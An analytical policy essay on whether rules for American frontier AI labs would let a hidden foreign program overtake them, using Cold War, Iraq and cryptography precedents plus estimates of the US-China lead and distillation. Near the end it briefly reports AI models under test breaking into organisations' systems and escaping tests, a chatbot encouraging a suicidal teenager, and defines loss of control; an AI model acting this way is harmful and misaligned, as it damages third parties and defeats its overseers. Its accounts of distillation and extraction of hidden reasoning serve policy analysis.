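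At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the program came to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Several ministries ran them, along with Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation. Some of the plants could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

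Western governments had suspicions but not much proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists thought that plausible. The secret really came out in 1989, when the director of one of the main research facilities defected to Britain. (Leitenberg dates this to late October and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas to March.)

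The Soviet program continued after it was exposed. American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, repeatedly denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it. Western aid later helped convert many of the civilian plants and gave outsiders access to them, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

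This is the best precedent for the secret-program argument, because a state signed a ban, broke it on an enormous scale, and hid the violation for most of two decades.

The Soviet program did not clearly make the American decision to give up biological weapons pointless. Nixon and his advisers hoped the decision would lead to arms control, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union. But they also had reasons that would have held even if they had known exactly what Moscow was going to do. They thought biological weapons had little military use because the weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and could spread disease to the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter or answer a biological attack. American research also risked showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which a country with nuclear superiority had good reason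 to avoid.

It's also hard to see what an American stockpile would have achieved against the Soviet one. Vaccines and detectors protect people from anthrax, and Nixon's order allowed defensive research to continue. The Soviet program did not produce a decisive lead. It had tested 13 agents by 1990, but its stocks still contained ordinary strains rather than genetically modified ones. Its bombers could not deliver them to any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a biological warhead on an ICBM. Europe and China were in more danger than the United States.

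The treaty's ban, which nobody could verify, probably made Western governments less worried than they should have been. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for attacks on their livestock and crops.

The comparison with AI is closest for rules that serve a domestic purpose regardless of what other countries do. It is weaker for a general halt, because Nixon gave up a weapon his advisers thought the country could do without, and hardly anyone in Washington thinks that about frontier AI.

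### The same argument in Moscow

Soviet officials also made a secret-program argument. The Soviet biological weapons program had stagnated by the late 1960s, and one of its scientists claimed that the military command had considered ending it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits the program's revival mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a gifted biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. He wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science was far behind, and seems to have decided that the army was its surest source. General Yefim Smirnov ran the program and wanted to keep it.

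Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told his fellow officers that the Americans had lied in 1969 and only moved their program into universities and private companies. The documents that could confirm this are still secret. But former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had all had to attend briefings where the KGB said the United States was still developing these weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well.

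There was no such American program, and Soviet intelligence never identified a location for one. The suspicion persisted, since a program scattered among universities and drug companies would be hard to find. After visiting the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, the Soviet health minister complained that the visit had been superficial.

After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army had helped create the suspicion by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a covert American program was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

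The lie's effect on the Soviet program is uncertain. Historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 book that it may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, having interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, he did not think the lie had affected the decision to violate the treaty. The two statements could both be true if the lie influenced what the program made but not whether it went ahead.

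Soviet scientists also learned from the real American program. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American program before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its bomblets. If the United States had continued its program, Soviet scientists would have had more to copy.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

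Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq twice a year to check the nuclear material it had declared. Governments already suspected that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, and President George H. W. Bush had warned about it, but they did not know how large Iraq's effort was.

After the Gulf War, the United Nations made Iraq accept much more intrusive inspections. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay (1992), who were both inspectors, values what the inspectors uncovered at perhaps $5–10 billion over a decade. The program had employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. One factory would have given Iraq enough material for a bomb within 18 to 30 months. It separated uranium with calutrons, machines built around large electromagnets, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then largely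 abandoned. Most experts considered calutrons obsolete and weren't looking for them.

The earlier inspections had failed mainly because they covered only what Iraq chose to declare. Even declared material was less protected than it seemed. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqi officials later admitted planning to divert their highly enriched uranium after a routine inspection in November 1990 and turn it into bomb material by April 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more access to undeclared places.

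After the surprise of 1991, analysts who had underestimated Iraq were determined not to do it again. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors returned that November after four years away, and by March 2003 they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded that month.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, though troops did find old shells from before the Gulf War. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 without keeping records good enough to prove it. Its officials were then evasive about these weapons for years, and foreign governments took this as evidence that Iraq still had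 them.

Policymakers also claimed more than the analysts could support. In 2008 John D. Rockefeller IV, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration had presented "intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent". The remark appears in a chronology by NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear threats.

In both periods, the most reliable information about Iraq came from inspectors who could go to undeclared sites. That access let them find the hidden program in 1991, and in early 2003 they found none because none existed. Someone who remembers only one of these cases will trust a suspicion too much if it is 1991 and too little if it is 2003.

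### Secret leads in cryptography

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key encryption, which now protects most payments on the internet, removed that need. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the same basic idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published essentially Cocks's method the following year. Nearly everyone believed academics had invented public-key encryption until GCHQ revealed its own work in 1997.

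GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography a few years before academics did and kept it secret for 27 years. The agency seems to have made little use of the discovery, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. The academics didn't know they were behind, and they caught up without help.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a longer lead in differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher, which can reveal the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, resisted it surprisingly well.

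In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of the DES cipher, disclosed that his team had known about an attack called differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. The NSA knew about it too, and after talking to the agency, IBM agreed to keep quiet because explaining the design choices would have revealed the technique. Academic researchers didn't publish the attack until 1990, so the agency was about 16 years ahead of the public, perhaps more.

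Critics long suspected that the NSA had tampered with part of the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to make the cipher easier to break. They were right that the agency knew something they didn't, but that knowledge had been used to make that part stronger. They were also right that the key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days.

The US government classed commercial encryption as a munition for export purposes until the end of 1996 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions around 2000. The restrictions were a nuisance to American software companies but did not stop researchers abroad from working on the same mathematics.

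### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

| Case | Physical plant | People involved | Inspection | Main employer of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs | Large and distinctive | Very many | None, only spying and photography | The state |
| Soviet biological weapons | 40–50 facilities, many with a civilian cover | Very many, but few knew the whole plan | None | The state |
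| Iraq before 1991 | Large factories | About 27,000 | Declared material only | The state |
| Iraq in 2003 | No active weapons plants found | No active program found | Broad access | The state |
| Secret cryptography | Almost none | Few | None | Mostly the agencies |
| Frontier AI | Very large data centres | Plausibly tens of thousands of researchers worldwide | No international system | Mostly companies |

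A covert AI program that matched the leading labs would need construction large enough for satellites to see, as Soviet missiles did. But analysts recognised the missile bases partly because they looked like the launch pads at the test range, whereas a secret data centre looks like any other. In this respect AI is more like the Soviet biological weapons program, which hid behind a real civilian industry making drugs and other products. Analysts also missed Iraq's calutron factory, even though it was big.

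A large staff doesn't guarantee that a secret program will soon be exposed. Thousands of people worked in the Soviet program for years before a senior scientist defected. Managers told them only what they needed to know, and the Communist Party controlled appointments to the important scientific posts. Chinese AI researchers have much more contact with foreigners than Soviet weapons scientists did, and many of them work for companies that publish their methods. The Chinese government could restrict both the contact and the publishing, though a sudden change would attract attention.

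No international inspectors check AI programs today, so a government could hide one without having to deceive inspectors. A future agreement that let inspectors visit only the data centres each country declared would have the same weakness as the inspections in Iraq before 1991. The Soviet case suggests that a ban with no inspections would be even worse.

Methods are the part of AI most like cryptography, since a few people with modest equipment can discover a new one. But Cocks's method was complete once he had written it down, whereas a state with a secret training method would still need a large cluster to use it.

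GCHQ and the NSA got ahead in cryptography when they employed many of the best cryptographers and few universities took the subject seriously. Most leading AI researchers, however, work for companies, and the NSA itself has relied on a commercial model, Anthropic's Mythos. That makes a similar government lead in AI less likely, at least in the United States. It is still possible, because companies can keep discoveries secret too, as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis for about two decades after talking to the NSA. A Chinese company would probably find it harder to refuse a government request for secrecy than IBM would have.

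## Would rules on domestic labs let a foreign program overtake them?

American rules could put a foreign program ahead only if they delayed American labs by more than the labs' current lead and the program kept its own pace. For the Chinese companies that publish their models, analysts can roughly estimate the size of that lead and whether the companies would keep their pace. For a covert program, they have to reason from what it would need.

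### How far ahead American labs are

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same level. Since 2023, the Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked only at China's best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. For most of 2025, the institute estimated the gap at six to ten months.

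The measured gap depends heavily on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese labs trailed by four to six months on tests with published questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks the labs may be tailoring their models to the published tests, possibly without meaning to.

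The estimated gap also depends on whether the analyst looks back to when Western labs had a comparable model or forward to when China will match the best current one. In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which was about as good as a Western model from four months before. But Elon Musk expected China to take more than six months, until early 2027, to match the best American models of that June. Zhipu's co-founder replied that it wouldn't take that long. Right after an American lab makes a big jump, the backward-looking gap can be short even though the jump will take a long time to match.

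All of these figures use release dates, but American labs often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out. A ChinaTalk article therefore adds two months, its writer's personal estimate, to Epoch AI's average, which makes the American lead about nine months.

None of these figures covers hidden models. But they would be badly misleading only if a Chinese military lab had a model ahead of anything Zhipu or DeepSeek has released by more than the seven months plus any further lead American labs have in unreleased models.

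### How drafting works

Chinese labs are closer to American ones than their computing power would suggest. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad, according to an IFP estimate reported by ChinaTalk. The gap between the two countries' total stocks is smaller, at roughly five to eight times. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculated that the labs' 16-fold advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about half that.

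ChinaTalk's explanation is drafting, a term from cycling. A rider close behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up while using much less energy. The best-known form of drafting in AI is distillation, which works like this:

1. The following lab sends a stronger model a great many questions, chosen to bring out the skills it wants.
2. It records the answers and, where it can get them, the steps of reasoning behind them.
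3. It trains its own model to produce the same text.
4. It usually then improves that model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed.

Copying a better model saves compute by skipping much of the search for new skills. A lab at the frontier has no better model to copy, so it has to find those skills through reinforcement learning (RL). Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half their compute on RL and related techniques. It also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The experiment shows how well copying can work, but because DeepSeek used its own model, it doesn't show how much any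 Chinese lab has gained from copying American ones.

Chinese labs appear to distil American models on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

Drafting also includes things that nobody would call theft. Frontier labs pay high prices for new training data and simulated RL tasks, but the sellers often offer the same material more cheaply some months later, so a lab that waits can get it for perhaps a tenth of the price. It can also read American researchers' posts about what worked, and learn what is worth building. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

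IFP estimated that distillation alone recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* equates this to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The evidence behind the 6.5 months is thin. IFP calibrated the estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments, and ChinaTalk calls such evidence scarce. The numbers also agree suspiciously well. Subtracting 6.5 from the 13 months attributed to the American compute advantage gives the lead that Epoch AI measures, but if the lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk thinks, drafting accounts for only four months. ChinaTalk also thinks drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, and its two views can both be right only if the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months.

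Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation. He co-wrote a report for IFP in August 2026, so his estimate may not be independent evidence.

Some people who follow the technical work closely think commentators greatly overstate the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agreed that distillation gives a new model a fantastic start in reasoning, but strongly disagreed that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed Anthropic's account of how three Chinese developers had used Claude and judged the likely effect very mixed.

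Some companies probably depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent labs distill because they are desperate for good data, whereas labs inside big technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. It added that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of it, which weakens the argument.

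### Would a hidden program slow down too?

A covert program could also keep up with leading labs by distilling their models, which means training its own model on their outputs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* examined Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, including some on ways to distil a model without its owner noticing. Researchers affiliated with the army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences did much of this work.

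A program that relies on American models slows down when American labs do. The slowdown is not immediate, because the program can keep learning from models that have already been released.

American rules wouldn't slow a foreign program that works without help from American models, but the lack of that help would leave it further behind. On IFP's figures, a program with all the compute of the Chinese labs would be about 13 months behind American labs without that help, compared with seven months with it. With half that compute and no help, it would be about 16 months behind. The state could give the program more chips by taking them from other users, but that would be harder to hide.

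This is a real problem for the secret-program argument. A hidden program would worry Americans most if it were close behind their labs and its progress didn't depend on what those labs did. These figures suggest it would be hard for a program to meet both conditions. It could do so by making a large breakthrough of its own, as GCHQ did in cryptography, or by stealing a finished model.

Unlike other ways of following a leader's work, theft can close the whole gap in a day. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. A spy can also take a model before its release, so keeping it off the market doesn't protect it.

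### Pricing a rule in months

IFP's figures give a rough way to convert lost compute into lost time. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If four doublings are worth 13 months, one is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. For a rule that leaves American labs with a share *s* of the compute they would otherwise have had, the cost is

3.25 × log₂(1/*s*) months of lead.

If a rule takes a tenth of their compute, *s* is 0.9, log₂(1/0.9) is about 0.15, and the cost is about half a month.

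| Compute lost | Lead lost | Remaining from a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1–2 days | Almost 7 months |
| 10% | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 3.25 months | 3.75 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

To use up all seven months, a rule would have to take about 78% of the labs' compute.

This calculation assumes that every doubling is worth the same amount of time, that China's compute stays the same relative to what the Americans would have had without the rule, and that a rule takes only money and compute from labs. It also assumes that Chinese labs keep their pace, which overstates the loss if their progress depends partly on following American labs.

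The amount of time a doubling of compute is worth is also uncertain. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, treats a tenfold compute advantage as worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. Halving American compute could therefore shorten the country's lead by as much as seven months. On the same conversion, though, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months against a rival that did not draft.

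The table covers a cut by a fixed percentage. A cap at a fixed level gets harsher every year because the labs' compute would otherwise have kept growing, so people who worry about caps are right to ask how long one would last. Training compute for notable models has grown fourfold a year, which means doubling every six months. If the labs would otherwise have grown at that rate, they would lose another 3.25 months of their lead for every six months the cap stayed in force, and a seven-month lead would last only about 13 months against a rival that kept its pace.

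### Safety plans and tests

The laws that American states have passed for frontier labs, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require things that cost much less than a cap would, such as safety plans and incident reports. Alexander estimated the cost of the most technical part of such laws, testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively, and he assumed a big company would spend $25 million. He put the cost of training a model such as GPT-6 at $25–75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

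People at AI labs told Alexander that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested it would equal 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the outside audits and chip-location reporting technology he expects to be demanded next. An American advantage of 10 to 1 would then become about 9.8 to 1. At 3.25 months per doubling, a 2% loss is equivalent to a delay of about three days.

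This estimate is informal, and it expresses delay as a share of cost even though a lab can't recover lost time by buying more chips. If a rule held up every training run for a month, it would shorten domestic labs' lead by about a month, however little the paperwork cost.

The opponents' most concrete complaint has been about time. David Sacks and others objected to the 90-day government review in Trump's abandoned executive order. That is much longer than three days, but the review would have come before release, so a lab could have kept developing its next model in the meantime.

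Anthropic has estimated that its new defences against distillation might reduce its revenue by about 5–7%, according to the Hindustan Times article on copying. That is much more than Alexander's 1%, though a share of revenue isn't directly comparable with a share of training costs, and testing a model doesn't involve losing customers.

Even if the true figure is twenty percent rather than Alexander's two, the loss is about a month. For comparison, he cites an IFP projection that allowing sales of advanced American chips to China would shrink the American compute advantage from 10 to 30 times down to about two times. By the same conversion, a drop from ten times to two would mean a loss of about seven and a half months.

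Alexander is more worried about rules for organisations that use AI. Under Colorado's 2024 law, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess each year whether it discriminates. He thinks laws like this could discourage small organisations from using AI at all, and that China hopes to win by putting AI to use. He may be right, but that objection has little to do with lab rules and applies whether or not a secret program exists.

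### Holding models back

A rule that delays release affects both the gap between the best domestic and foreign models in existence and the gap between the best ones on sale.

Suppose American labs have to hold every new model for an extra six months. Their research continues, so at first their best models, including unreleased ones, stay as far ahead of China's as before. But Chinese labs keep releasing models while the American labs release none, so after six months a seven-month lead in released models has shrunk to about one month. Newspapers would probably report that China had almost caught up.

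If American labs delayed a release by six months, Chinese labs would go six months without a new American model to learn from. In ChinaTalk's example, learning from American models is worth about six months to the Chinese labs, so the delay might not change the balance much. ChinaTalk argues that release delays would probably sustain the true American lead and might even widen it. Delays would also slow a secret program that distils released American models, but not one that steals them before release.

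The labs would lose sales during the delay, and less revenue could eventually mean fewer chips. ChinaTalk expects the labs to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Slowing development itself

Limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, do reduce the true lead. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would lose a chunk of it but probably not all. Amodei wrote in his essay that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as they are ahead. If they slow down more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

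Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for IFP, that the United States could probably enforce limits at home today by threatening legal action, but that acting alone might put its companies at a disadvantage. They propose setting thresholds in advance for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety work and to new uses of existing models. The policy would reduce the US lead only if labs reached the thresholds, and the size of the reduction would depend on how often they did.

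Limits on domestic labs would shrink their lead less if foreign programs slowed down too. In *America First*, mtslive thinks slowing American labs would very plausibly slow open models from the rest of the world. Some experts compare China's labs to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it.

If American labs halted for a long time, Chinese labs could use what had already leaked out to catch up, then keep advancing, more slowly, with their own chips and able researchers. Their reliance on American advances would delay their taking the lead but wouldn't prevent it.

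Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* distinguishes between the ways a lab with little compute can gain on one with a lot. Copying the leader's innovations or learning from its models mainly helps the smaller lab catch up, though catching up makes it easier to overtake later. To overtake, the smaller lab has to innovate faster, and its innovations must help it more than they help the larger lab. If both labs adopt the same innovation, a leader with ten times the compute keeps that advantage.

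Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to have reached much the same view. He banned the company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese outlet that gave a different reason, which was that distilling Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to surpass Claude.

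### Rules that slow the follower

Some rules on American labs would slow foreign programs, including secret ones. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation, though reporting security practices only helps if publicity or fear of lawsuits leads labs to improve them. IFP's report goes further, recommending that the military, the intelligence agencies and others agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

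The labs have meanwhile strengthened their defences against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1% of the time. Both companies are describing their own products, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

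Chinese labs already have some ways to learn from American models. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models learned well from the reconstructions. Coding is especially hard to protect. A model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to reveal each action, and a Chinese lab can run the code to check whether it works. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where China has gained most from following American models and where it is closest to the United States. Coding matters a great deal for both hacking and AI research.

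Washington has also restricted rented compute. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, some overseas data centres need permission to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. Lin Feng reported in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model was behind schedule. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

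Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin Feng interviewed, expects defences against distillation to hurt the smaller updates that labs make between flagship models, and limits on compute to hurt the long training runs for the flagships. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late 2026 that the gap for open-weight models, recently three to six months, could grow to nine months.

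The rule on rented compute lengthens domestic labs' lead over foreign programs, though it isn't a lab rule in the usual sense. With a longer lead, lab rules could slow domestic labs more without letting a foreign program overtake them.

Better defences against distillation leave a rival further behind, but they also mean it no longer slows down when American labs do. Supporters of regulation sometimes cite both the longer lead and the rival's dependence on American models, but they can't count both in full. On IFP's figures, the trade-off still looks good for the United States. Ending distillation altogether would extend the lead to about 13 months, and a rule that then halved American compute would leave a lead of nearly ten.

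The Hindustan Times article on copying suggests that American labs may eventually regret stopping rivals from distilling their models. Some Chinese researchers already doubt the wisdom of relying on distillation, and if the defences push them to find new methods, the United States could face a more capable competitor in several years. That worry is reasonable, but it's an odd reason to leave the models unprotected now.

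### The rules in China

Chinese labs are regulated too. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public, so they add to the burden on DeepSeek, which runs a public chatbot, but would not apply to a military lab.

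Beijing has also tightened and loosened its control over the years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an early period of heavy investment and little regulation, a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, and then a looser period when the government wanted growth and needed to catch up in AI. Since early 2025, according to Carnegie, China has been more confident about its technology while its economy has been weak, the first time since 2017 that the two have diverged in this way. Carnegie therefore thinks China's next moves are unusually hard to predict. The crackdown and the loosening that followed give Americans reason to doubt both that China will never restrain its labs and that it will match American restraint.

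Some Chinese policies slow the country's labs for reasons unrelated to safety. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, in January 2026, the Chinese government told companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry. The government may also restrict the release of Chinese models abroad, which the Trivium China Podcast discussed as a possibility after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Foreign analysts would then have fewer models to test and would know less about rivals that now release their models openly.

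### Why the lead might not be enough

The hardest objection to answer is that AI could speed up AI research, which could make a small lead grow very quickly. If automation tripled the pace of research, to use a made-up figure, a seven-month lead would amount to 21 months of progress at the old pace. A country that gave up three months of its lead shortly before research sped up would lose much more than the table suggests, and it might never catch a rival that automated research first.

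The evidence is mixed on whether this has begun. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of the tasks in that research by 2032.

Automation would still favour whoever has more compute, since automated researchers run on chips and need more chips for their experiments. A follower might also find it harder to benefit from the leaders' progress, because labs could keep their best research models off the market. But a hidden program that stole one of those models would gain its own automated researchers. The prospect of automated research is therefore a strong argument for security rules and against long, one-sided limits on development, but it gives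 very little reason to oppose making a lab publish a safety plan.

The American lead may also be too small to absorb a slowdown. Sacks has said that the United States is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". If the lead were four months, the minimum Epoch AI has measured, halving American compute would leave less than one month. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* explains why even a temporary reversal could be dangerous. A country with much better models might be able to hack a rival's banks while its own defences held, and the victim would have no obvious way to respond short of war.

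Several people in Washington told Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, that tighter controls on China would make them more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead the United States would need to be, none could clearly say. Without a number, any rule that delays American labs by even a day can seem to give up too much of the lead.

Qian also examined whether talent would let China speed up while America slows. She found that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although people who expect China to gain point to prominent researchers who have gone home, such as the head of Moonshot. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs offer, and the shortage of chips leaves their researchers less free to try out ideas. The retention figure covers only people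 who had already moved to the United States. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. Noahpinion warns that the Trump administration could drive out Chinese researchers who want to stay in America. Such a shift in talent would probably take years to affect the frontier, so it matters more for a long slowdown than for a short one.

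China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China has less per person, but neither fact would stop a government from supplying a data centre it cared about. Her better reply is that power is useless without chips. Cheap electricity lets China run less efficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks.

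Some Americans fear that China's surveillance system gives its labs a vast private supply of data. Qian points out that labs in both countries train their models mostly on the same largely Western internet, where about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese, and that Chinese companies rarely share their data with one another. Raw data also matters less than it used to. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the first stage of training, which uses most of the raw data, took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take about 7% by late 2026. Later stages need specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is still young.

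Most of these replies depend on China remaining short of chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives a similar answer on electricity, but confidently predicts an American lead only if AI progress is fast. If the decisive advances don't come until the 2030s, it predicts that China will be in a strong position. A limit that would leave American labs ahead in 2027 might therefore lose them the lead a few years later.

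## Which risks do rules on labs reduce whatever a foreign program does?

Being overtaken by a foreign program is only one of the risks of AI. Between April and July 2026, models that American companies were testing or using internally broke into the computer systems of at least five organisations, with no foreign program involved.

### How far each risk depends on a rival

Accidents at a domestic lab hardly depend on what a foreign rival does. If an American company's model gets out of a test and damages somebody's systems, the cause lies in that model and the company's precautions. The same goes for harm to people who use American products, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager. A domestic rule could in principle remove nearly all the harm that domestic models do in these ways. Foreign models may do similar harm, but it would add to the domestic harm rather than replace it.

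Unlike the risk of accidents, the risk of criminal misuse depends partly on foreign companies. Suppose a law made American labs stop their public models from helping with ransomware. A criminal could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, and since the best of those trail American models by some months, the law would mostly delay the criminal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of the company's own models. The delay would still help, because defenders could use it to fix their systems.

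Rules on labs do less to prevent criminal misuse when criminals can switch to models that anyone can download. A secret program doesn't release its models, so criminals can't switch to them unless one leaks. The secret-program argument is therefore a much weaker objection to rules against criminal misuse than pointing to DeepSeek's downloadable models.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. If the system is capable enough, the damage could reach everyone, whichever country it started in. Rules on American labs lower the chance that this starts in America but don't change the chance that it starts in China. The American share of the risk is probably larger at first, because if American labs are about seven months ahead, the first systems able to cause such a disaster will probably be theirs.

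The risk of a shift in military power depends mainly on what the rival does. No testing requirement for an American lab will stop the Chinese army from fielding better drones. Apart from rules that make models harder to steal, lab rules can reduce this risk very little, and they could increase it by slowing American labs down.

An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. If he is right, a law that delays a lab by three days barely affects the military balance. But his reasoning also makes the American lead less reassuring, because a rival that deploys AI faster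 can cancel it out.

Cyberattacks are probably an exception, because an army can use a hacking model without building anything or retraining many soldiers. A hidden model would also matter most in cyberattacks.

### Adding two risks together

Suppose, for illustration, that a domestic program and a foreign program each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that the two chances are independent. The chance that both avoid disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If a rule removed the domestic risk, the chance would fall to 10%.

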